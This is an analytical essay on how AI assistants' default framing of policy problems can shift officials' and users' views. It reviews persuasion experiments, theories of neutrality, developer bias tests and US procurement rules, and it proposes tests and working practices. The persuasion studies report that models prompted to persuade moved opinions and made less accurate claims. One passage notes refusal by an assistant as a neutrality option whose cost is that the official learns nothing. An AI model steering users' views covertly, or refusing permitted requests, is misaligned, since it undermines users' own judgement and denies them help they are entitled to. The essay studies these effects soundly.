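Writing assistants can influence opinions without any conversation. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short statement on whether social media is good for society, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3 that always favored one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

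Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than those who wrote alone. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They had given their opinions weeks earlier. Those with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those without it did not.

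The shift in the first experiment also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested text. These users selected themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result fits Bhat and colleagues' account of reactive writing, since people can react to a suggestion without accepting it. The experiments can't establish why opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. Alternatively, the assistant's points may come to mind more easily when people are asked for an opinion, and their judgement may change because they have different considerations in mind.

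The researchers programmed these assistants to argue for one side throughout. An ordinary writing assistant might suggest a point about rents in one paragraph and one about addiction in the next, and their effects could partly cancel out.

### Deliberate persuasion and incidental framing

The largest study in this field covers only deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message from the same model.

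The models persuaded best when they supplied information. A prompt that told them to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a basic prompt that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99).

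Choosing which facts to mention is a form of emphasis framing, even when the assistant makes no appeal to values. The finding that facts outperformed appeals to values therefore doesn't mean that framing matters little. The study compared ways of arguing for a chosen conclusion, so it can't show how much the choice of facts influences people when the assistant isn't arguing for a conclusion.

A single answer that incidentally frames a problem should usually have less influence than a deliberate campaign of persuasion. In a campaign, somebody decides what users should believe, and the model argues for it in every message and can answer objections as they come up. Incidental framing isn't meant to promote a particular belief, and the assistant may drop its emphasis as soon as the official asks about something else. The effects of GPT-4o's default and deliberately liberal history summaries suggest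 the same difference.

Incidental framing could partly make up for this because people have less reason to resist a description than an argument, and because the framing can be present in every ordinary answer. Its total effect depends on how stable the assistant's default framing is.

Fact-checking also helps less against incidental framing, because an answer that stresses only the housing side of rough sleeping can be correct in every sentence. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which gives a careful reader errors to find.

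The same study found that persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed a model than on its size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in training computation. The persuasiveness and default emphasis of a 2026 assistant are therefore hard to predict from its general ability. The default emphasis could have changed in both direction and strength since these experiments.

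### Does noticing the bias help?

Knowing that an assistant is biased may not protect an official from its influence. In the mayor experiment, 54 percent of the people with a biased bot correctly said that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people were swayed less than the others. They found weak evidence that people who claimed to know more about AI were less affected.

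Neither finding is firm. The groups were small, and people judged the bot's bias only after talking to it, so the conversation could have affected their answer. The published analysis also adds AI knowledge and bias detection as separate factors. That can show whether knowledgeable people shifted more to the left or right on average, but not whether knowledge protected them by reducing the effect of the bot's bias.

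Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the effect of awareness more directly by randomly assigning warnings that the assistant was biased. Warning people before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift, and co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of those who received the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which suggests that the bias was not obvious to most of them.

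A different warning, that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own party, did make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, chose 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued against that view in a three-round conversation with each person. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among people who had first read the warning. The warning included a photograph of the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker beside a politician from the other party.

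The true percentage reduction may be larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed a mistaken view, and some would have given a more moderate answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in both groups, the warning would have cut persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by about a third, so most of the effect would remain even after this adjustment.

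DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning may have worked where the others failed because of its content. They told people that the system was against their side, which gave them a reason to argue back, and the transcripts show that they wrote and argued more. A writing assistant also doesn't give people an opponent to argue with. A general notice that an assistant may be biased is more like the warnings that failed.

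Greater resistance to an assistant does not necessarily mean better judgement. In this experiment, ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists hold, so people who resisted them were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. An official who distrusts an assistant because of its supposed politics may reject a sound point about rent control along with a slanted one.

### Demand effects, persistence and competing sources

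Participants sometimes guess what researchers want and provide it, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is greatest in experiments that ask the same question before and after a conversation. The mayors, for example, submitted a budget, received criticism of it and then had to submit another, which could easily suggest that the researchers expected a revision. The neutral group also faced that pressure, so the pressure can't explain the whole difference between the bots, but some people may have followed the adviser's direction out of politeness.

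Xu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for opinions only once, after participants had seen the page, and participants couldn't compare their page with anyone else's. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the purpose of their study among unrelated questions and, in the second experiment, collected participants' initial opinions weeks in advance. Since the effects appear in these designs too, experimenter demand is unlikely to explain them all.

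There is less evidence on how long these effects last. The experiments on defence, search summaries, budgets and writing assistants all measured opinions soon after people had used the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Those conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were designed to persuade, so the effect of reading a single summary might fade faster.

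An effect that lasts only a few hours may still influence a budget, though. If an official sends a recommendation while her opinion is still shifted, the minister may approve it before the shift fades, and the signed budget stays in place even if she returns to her earlier view. Someone who asks the same assistant about the same problem every week also keeps renewing the effect. None of these studies tested that.

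Competing information should weaken a frame, as it does in framing experiments without AI. The search experiment is the best test of this, because every page included results that contradicted the summary, but those results didn't cancel its effect. Many participants may have read the summary and skimmed the rest. In the defence and budget experiments, people heard from only one bot and had no other sources. An official who talks to colleagues or reads a lobby group's reply will usually get more competing information, unless those sources rely on the same assistant.

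### How much the persuasion studies exaggerate

DiGiuseppe and Robison argue that earlier experiments may overstate how persuasive AI will be in real politics. At the time, most people had no strong opinion about chatbots' politics. That is changing in the United States, where President Trump has often called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. As more people see a particular assistant as belonging to the other side, its influence on them should fall. Its influence might rise among people who see it as being on their side, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment didn't test this.

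Paid studies also require people to engage with the chatbot. The mayors had to send at least three messages and the participants in the defence study at least six. Someone who glances at an answer and returns to her own draft gets much less exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two exchanges, and people stayed for an average of seven, so some of the engagement was voluntary. But talking about politics with a chatbot for a small payment is different from looking something up at work.

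The choice of comparison also affects the results. Hackenburg and colleagues compared most of their conversations with no persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a human benchmark, a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. Neither comparison shows how much more influence an assistant has than the briefings and colleagues an official would otherwise rely on. The assistant could have only slightly more influence, or less.

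These objections are stronger against predictions that chatbots will transform people's politics than against a modest claim about framing. In the studies where the AI text made no direct recommendation, effects on opinion ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and some effects on policy support were too small to detect. An effect of that size rarely changes a firm view, but it could change an official's choice between two options they consider about equally good.

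### From survey participants to officials

All of these experiments recruited members of the public. Lucau and Voicu cite research on AI and politics in which models simulate European Parliament votes or carry out legislative research, but the persuasion experiments they describe dealt with voters. A parliament could test its own members by giving them briefings on the same bill, varying only the emphasis.

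Expertise might protect officials, but the evidence from the public is mixed. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who said they knew little about the topic, but summaries of harms did not. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that people who claimed to know more about an economic topic responded differently to the warnings. Both studies used people's own ratings of their knowledge, and a civil servant who has worked on housing benefit for ten years knows far more than most survey participants who call themselves familiar with an issue.

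Real officials also have less freedom than the invented mayors. A mayor who wanted to move 8 percent of a budget from schools to policing would need the agreement of the council, the finance department and perhaps the courts. Most of the money would already be committed to salaries and contracts. The same influence would face fewer obstacles in a small discretionary fund or the wording of a recommendation, which one official can change alone.

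## What neutral problem framing could mean

An assistant can be neutral about a proposal by not taking a side. Neutrality about problem definitions is harder to describe, because anyone who recommends a remedy has already treated something as a problem.

The Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi built a method of policy analysis on this point. Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, starts from the premise that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. A scheme to train women for promotion, for example, implies that women lack training, and not that employers promote unfairly. She calls the implied diagnosis a problem representation and asks six questions about it:

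1. What does the policy represent the problem to be?
2. What assumptions does this rest on?
3. How did it come about?
4. What does it leave unquestioned?
5. What effects does it have?
6. Where do people produce and defend it, and how could others challenge it?

Analysts then have to ask the same questions about their own proposals. Bacchi has since revised the list in a new book, according to Foucault News' *Carol Bacchi, What’s the Problem Represented to Be?* (2026).

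Her questions apply even to a plain request such as "How should the city respond to rough sleeping?" This wording defines the problem as sleeping outdoors, which leaves out families in temporary rooms and people on friends' sofas. It also treats the problem as the city's to solve, although national rules may govern benefits. The word "respond" fits helping people who have already lost their homes better than it fits keeping people housed.

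Bacchi's full claim is stronger than the idea that people see one problem from several angles. In *"Problem representations" Part II*, on her website, she calls the policy and the problem representation "coterminous", because the policy contains the representation. In *Problematizations in health policy* (2016), she criticises Kingdon and some framing theorists for still tending to treat problems as things that exist outside the policy process. She also objects to the slogan "what works", which takes the problem for granted. But she doesn't deny that people live in troubling conditions, and she doesn't hold that every account of those conditions is equally good.

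People slept in doorways long before cities had policies about it, so a reader may doubt the full claim. But the weaker claim is enough to show that every recommendation contains a problem definition. If an assistant can be neutral at all, its neutrality has to lie in how it chooses among definitions, how many it presents, or how openly it does so.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers should aim for partial neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They give several reasons why complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is itself a political view, doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side, and anyone who values neutrality is already committed to values such as tolerance. Developers also train models on text and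 ratings from people who have opinions.

The argument about moderate views shows that an assistant can't become neutral by picking the middle position, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that describes several positions without picking one. The argument about inaction matters more to officials, because an assistant that declines to discuss rough sleeping leaves the current policy as the only one under consideration.

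Fisher and colleagues then describe eight approximations of neutrality at three levels: a single answer, a whole system and all the systems in use. The table applies them to the question about rough sleeping.

| Level | Approximation | What the assistant or developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declines to answer | The official learns nothing |
| Answer | Avoidance | Gives a related fact, such as the latest count of rough sleepers | Can frustrate or confuse the official |
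| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Long answers; disputes over what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | Takes a view and labels its bias | The bias remains |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Answers everyone alike | Ignores relevant differences between users |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's views | Reinforces those views |
| System | System transparency | Publishes the system's known leanings | The leanings remain |
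| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Lets users choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers; some unsafe systems |

These eight approaches have different goals, and two of them conflict. Under uniform neutrality, a system's answers should stay much the same whatever it knows about the user. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M(x|K) is the answer system M gives to question x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information. Reflective neutrality requires answers to change with that information, so a developer has to choose between the two.

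If neutrality means diversity across AI systems, their answers must differ by more than some threshold. Whether they do depends on what researchers measure, since ten assistants could differ widely in tone and politics and still all name rents as the cause of a problem. An official whose department has bought only one assistant also gains little from the variety among the others.

When Fisher and colleagues tested several models, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 percent of political opinion questions. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21 percent without labelling its bias. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69 percent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. These models are old, but the results show an assistant can offer too many perspectives as well as too few.

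### Facts alone, or the official's own frame

An assistant restricted to plain facts might tell the official how many people sleep rough, how fast rents have risen and how long people wait for addiction treatment. She could check each figure and draw her own conclusions. But Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that a writer can mislead people with true statements by omitting some facts and cherry-picking others. The three facts above don't cover late benefit payments, so they give the official no reason to think about that problem.

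A defender of plain facts could fix the list of facts in advance. The council might publish ten figures that every answer about rough sleeping must include, and critics could then see the selection and ask for an eleventh. This is better than a selection that changes with every answer, but the figures still don't determine what the city should do.

Stray also rejects the related standard that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to leave opinions unchanged, but it would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade somebody.

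An assistant could also adopt whatever frame the official uses. A housing officer would get a plan for cheaper homes, and a police officer would get a plan for patrols. The official, unlike the software, is accountable for the decision, which is a good reason to let her define the problem. But she may not have chosen the frame in her prompt, and the assistant can repeat it as if it were a finding, as in AlgorithmWatch's test with two politicians' offices.

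The best defence of this standard limits it to certain tasks, such as explaining the causes of a problem. A police chief who asks for a patrol plan should get one, but if she asks why rough sleeping has risen, the answer shouldn't depend on her job.

### Several frames, equal or weighted

An assistant could instead write four paragraphs of equal length, one each on housing costs, public order, illness and benefit administration. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought people should engage with opposing views in their most persuasive form. The practical advantage for an official is that her list of options includes both rent support and faster benefit payments.

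If every frame gets equal space, however, an issue's share of the answer depends on how the frames are counted. With four frames, housing gets 25 percent. If the developer splits housing into "too few homes" and "rents too high", it gets two paragraphs out of five, or 40 percent, although nothing in the city has changed.

Weak accounts also look stronger beside good ones. American broadcasters had this problem under the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that required them to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* recounts critics' complaint that the rule led networks to avoid contentious subjects for fear of having to give everyone time. Regulators repealed it in 1987. An assistant could reduce the problem by including only plausible frames and giving each the same quality of treatment, whatever its length. People would then argue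 about which frames are plausible, which is more useful than arguing about word counts.

Public support could be one basis for weighting frames. If most residents blame addiction for homelessness, an answer would spend most of its length on addiction. This approach has some democratic appeal, but few residents know how benefit rules work, and rough sleepers are too few to register in most polls. Public opinion also partly reflects what people have read, including answers from assistants. Support works better for deciding which frames an answer must include than for deciding how much space each one gets. Stray suggests including positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. The second condition could bring in a cause that voters rarely mention.

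Weighting by evidence works well for claims about causes. If records show that only 3 percent of a city's rough sleepers had a late benefit payment before losing their homes, late payments aren't the main cause there, even if the public believes they are. Evidence can't rank remedies until somebody decides what counts as success, which is Bacchi's point about "what works". Measuring success by nights in stable housing will tend to favour new homes, while measuring it by fewer tents in parks will tend to favour patrols.

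Researchers also test some remedies far more than others, so an assistant's answer might spend a page on a remedy with ten disappointing trials and one line on a change to payment rules that nobody has studied. The assistant can partly correct for this by naming the outcome each study measured and by distinguishing remedies that showed no benefit in studies from those that haven't been studied.

### An answer that every side accepts as fair

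Stray himself proposes that the people who disagree should judge whether an answer is neutral. Under his standard of "maximum equal approval", an assistant should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same approval rate on every side. This gives a measurable form to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which the test is whether the main parties to a dispute can agree that an article presents their views fairly. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger likewise lists among his principles of neutrality that all sides agree a text represents them fairly, and he accepts that a text can be more or less neutral.

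Stray and colleagues define the standard formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of answer y, from 0 to 1. Some answers can be improved for one side at no cost to the other. The rest form the Pareto frontier, P, and the most neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap:

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as gun control and the minimum wage. Each person stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval for some answers. The balanced ones gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs.

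| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides liked them almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more. Balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15 percent. People approved of balanced answers only about 8 percent less than of answers that took their own side.

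On some issues, people objected to any mention of the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for a balanced answer than for a conservative one. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

A change in tone may also make users like an answer more without adding content. Stanford's business school reports that when Andrew Hall and his co-authors prompted models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and better. Those answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", which can also appear in an answer that omits the option an official needs.

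The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of problem definitions. Stray and colleagues chose one survey question for each issue, such as whether to move money from the police to social services, and sorted people into sides by their replies. People on both sides could approve of an answer that never mentions rents, because the survey question defines the dispute as one about police budgets. Raters can object if an answer leaves out their own view, but they won't notice that it also leaves out an explanation they have never heard.

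Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides in public opinion data instead of choosing them by hand. Researchers could ask people an open question about what causes rough sleeping and group them by their replies. Those who blame benefit delays would then count as a side, and an assistant's answer that ignored them would score badly. The method can't handle many groups (Stray thinks the practical limit may be three to five), so somebody would still have to decide which to leave out.

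### Stating the frame

An assistant could also use one frame and name it instead of seeking balance. Its answer might begin, "This treats rough sleeping as a shortage of cheap homes." The official would get a short, usable answer and could ask for another frame. This is a specific form of what Fisher and colleagues call output transparency.

Labels have done little to counter persuasion. In the experiments with writing assistants, general warnings about bias made no difference. A model may also describe its own frame wrongly, since its explanation of why it wrote something may be inaccurate.

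But the aim here is to restore missing options, which may be easier than making people resist an argument. Unlike a warning that an assistant "may be biased", a sentence saying that the answer leaves out treatment places and faster benefit payments gives an official two specific things to look up. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials would act on it, but it adds only one sentence to the answer and doesn't require agreement on how much space each frame deserves.

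### What impartial civil servants do

Governments already have a working idea of neutrality for their advisers, and it doesn't require neutrality between political aims. Britain's Civil Service Code defines impartiality as acting on the merits of the case and "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions". Under this standard, civil servants help an elected government build the social housing it promised, and work just as hard on treatment centres if the next government prefers those.

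The Code also requires objectivity, which means basing advice on rigorous analysis of the evidence and presenting the options and facts accurately. A civil servant should tell a minister that new homes won't help people who can't manage a tenancy alone, even if the minister would rather not hear it. The elected government sets the aim, but she should rely on the evidence to determine what causes the problem.

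A better version of the user's-own-frame standard would depend on what the user is asking. A ministry could reasonably instruct its assistant to work within current policy when staff ask how to deliver that policy, but not when they ask why rough sleeping has risen. One could test an assistant by changing the government's stated aim in the prompt and checking that the delivery plan changes while the explanation of the rise in rough sleeping stays the same.

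The comparison with civil servants has limits. Ministers have authority to set aims because of an election, and a supplier's hidden instruction or a stray phrase in a junior official's prompt doesn't carry that authority. A parliamentary committee can question a senior civil servant about her advice, and her department can discipline her. Bacchi would add that aims and diagnoses are hard to separate. A promise to end rough sleeping by building homes contains a view of the cause, so an adviser who treats the whole promise as the aim also accepts that view.

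### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat neutrality mainly as fairness between political viewpoints. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the answers on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than others, and refusing without good reason.

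On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the worst model scored 0.138, and the then-new GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate is a poor guide to bias in policy work, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If only one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could still be biased.

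The test for one-sided coverage comes closest to measuring how an answer defines a problem, since it penalises answers that omit legitimate perspectives. But the grader has to recognise what is missing, and a question can make that easy by listing the perspectives. OpenAI's example of a neutral question is about the US border's role in "security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests", so an answer only has to follow that list. Officials who ask about rough sleeping seldom include a list of perspectives in their question.

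Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for two essays, each defending one party's health policy. Its main score, even-handedness, is high if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

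| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them, which could have favoured Anthropic's models, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of a sample. The researchers ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their standard hidden instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, which also makes the comparison less fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This suggests that even when judging stance, graders can mistake a neutral tone for balanced content.

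Both companies have since released several newer models. In May 2026, Stray and colleagues still found that liberals approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did, by 0.12 points for GPT 5.4 and 0.06 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude result is consistent with Anthropic's high score because a model can serve two opposing requests equally well and still lean one way when the user doesn't ask for a side.

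### Ideological neutrality in US federal contracts

The US government requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be neutral. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

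The order therefore combines three of the standards above. Truth-seeking resembles the standard of plain facts, the exception for prompted judgements resembles the standard of the user's own frame, and the exception for visible judgements resembles the standard of an open statement.

The ban covers only what developers do on purpose. It targets conduct such as an operator secretly steering answers about rough sleeping towards addiction for political reasons. A model that rarely mentions benefit payments because they rarely appeared in its training text would probably comply.

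Bacchi's questions also apply to the order. The order represents the problem as ideology that developers put into models. Its only example of such dogma is from the left, so it already takes a position on where the danger lies. Supporters can point to real failures, such as Google's Gemini depicting female popes, but Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) lists that case beside one in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

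In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo keeps both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report answers that break them. Suppliers must provide basic documents about the model, and agencies can also ask for hidden instructions or the results of bias tests. The memo gives an example of a bias test that uses pairs of political prompts, similar to Anthropic's. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

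Individual agencies then wrote their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a procurement letter in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of it.

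The final clause is softer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

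The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. Harper reports that its October 20 memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides templates for both principles that military buyers can adapt for their contracts. A company could now face different wording from two federal customers for the same model. Neither version specifies how many explanations of a policy problem an answer should include.

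### Passing a stance test with one problem definition

Suppose a tester asks an assistant for two essays, one for compulsory treatment of rough sleepers and one against, and the assistant writes both with equal care. The first argues that untreated addiction kills people, and the second that forced treatment fails and drives people away from services. The assistant would get full marks on a paired-prompt test, and people on both sides might well approve. Yet both essays treat rough sleeping as an addiction problem, so an official reading them would not come across rent support or faster benefit payments.

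More pairs would help only if they covered different remedies, and each pair would still tell the assistant which remedy to consider. Audits of stance such as IssueBench have the same limitation. A better test has to leave the cause open, check which definitions of the problem appear, and see whether they fit the facts.

Researchers could start with a list of plausible definitions for each problem. People from several departments and local charities would write it with people who have slept rough. No language model would help, since it might omit the same definitions from the list as it does from its answers. For rough sleeping, the list might contain the four definitions used here: housing, public order, illness and benefit administration.

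The researchers would then write four files about invented cities, with the evidence in each clearly supporting one definition. In one city, rents have doubled and benefits arrive on time. In another, flats stand empty and benefits arrive six weeks late. Each assistant would answer an open question about each file many times, and coders would record the main cause each answer gave, as in an audit of default frames. The coders would count a definition as covered only if the answer gave at least one remedy for it. The same assistants would also take an ordinary stance test. The invented results below show why all three measures matter.

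| Assistant | Answers in favour, stance test | Definitions covered, out of 4 | Main cause fits the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.1 | 25% |
| B | 50% | 4.0 | 25% |
| C | 50% | 3.2 | 85% |

All three assistants look perfectly balanced on stance. Assistant A names illness as the main cause in every city, so it is right about one file in four, and it almost never mentions anything else. B always lists all four definitions and puts housing first, whatever the file contains. An official using B would see every option but get no help choosing among them. C is the most useful because it usually finds the main cause and mentions most of the alternatives, but it would score lower than B on any test that counted only the number of perspectives.

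Whoever writes the list still decides which omissions count. Publishing the list would let outsiders propose additions, and the researchers could then recode the stored answers without questioning the assistants again. Evidence about real cities is less clear than the evidence in the files, so a good score would show that an assistant can follow clear evidence, but not that it would settle a real dispute correctly.

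Bacchi's questions also apply to the test, because every file is written on the assumption that rough sleeping is the problem and the city should deal with it. The researchers could add a broader question, such as "What is going wrong with housing and support in this city?", and record how often an assistant mentions families in temporary rooms.

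## Practices that keep alternative problem definitions in view

Officials have to use whichever assistant their department has bought, however well it does on such tests. They can still decide when to consult it, what to ask and what to write down. Most official guidance barely covers those decisions and calls only for a person to check the result.

### What "human oversight" usually leaves out

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines, Helming and Marsh object that rules requiring a "human in the loop" seldom specify what the human should look for beyond factual errors and obvious discrimination.

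The UK government's ten principles for AI ask for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tell staff to verify outputs. The AI policy of Government Communications suggests keeping a human in the loop to reduce bias against people with protected characteristics. Ministers revised other guidance around the start of October 2026. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, it holds officials responsible for what they produce with AI and tells them to check it for inaccuracies, bias or unfairness. An accurate brief on rough sleeping could pass all these checks without mentioning benefit payments.

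Helming and Marsh advise officials to regard anything a chatbot writes as a rough version containing choices that the officials themselves have not made, and to show which of those choices they questioned and which they kept. Under their guidelines, one named person is responsible for the use of the chatbot and keeps a short record, and a second person checks it. The guidelines apply when a chatbot could affect the goal, causes, interests or options that officials consider, but not when it only copies figures into a table.

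*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers a broader framework based on control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Fairness is the most relevant to problem definition because it requires officials to identify the groups, ideas and perspectives that a model has under-represented and to look for them elsewhere. Both documents are recommendations, and nobody appears to have tested whether officials who follow them consider more options. Some of the individual practices have better support.

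| Practice | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a problem statement first | Anchoring on the assistant's definition | Experiments on related writing tasks |
| Ask for several definitions | The default frame | Mixed results from other creative tasks |
| Vary the wording, reader and model | The frame in the official's own prompt | Tests of models' answers, not of officials |
| Keep prompts and drafts | Influence that later readers can't see | Recommended or required, but untested |
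| Ask affected people and opposing experts | Omissions the official and the assistant share | Indirect |
| Compare use across teams | The same frame in many departments | Recommended only |

### Writing the problem down first

Before opening the assistant, an official can spend a few minutes writing down what she thinks is wrong, who could act and which options she already knows. People often skip this step. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) points out that assistants give fluent answers even to vague goals, and that users are reluctant to challenge a good first suggestion. The INSEAD trial also supports starting alone, because only the students who used a model to formulate the problem lost strategic focus.

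Working on a problem alone before using a chatbot can help, but it can backfire when time is short. In the most relevant test, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people used a set of conflicting documents to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Some had a chatbot from the start, while others had it only for the last third of the session or not at all. People who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents when they had 30 minutes, but with only ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays.

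The essay scores depended mainly on how many arguments people drew from the documents and how good those arguments were, so they are better evidence of what people considered than an opinion rating would be. But the researchers had already set the question, so nobody had to define the problem. The people who got the chatbot late also had to wait two-thirds of the session for it. A three-line statement takes an official far less time, although it may also help less.

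In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that software could enforce. People wrote essays about the four-day working week. One group could use a tutoring chatbot throughout but couldn't ask the AI to write for them until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. On average, text copied from the AI made up 27 percent of this group's essays, compared with 47 percent for people with an ordinary chatbot. This group also sent more than twice as many prompts, but they didn't spend significantly longer in total on the essay and a later checking task.

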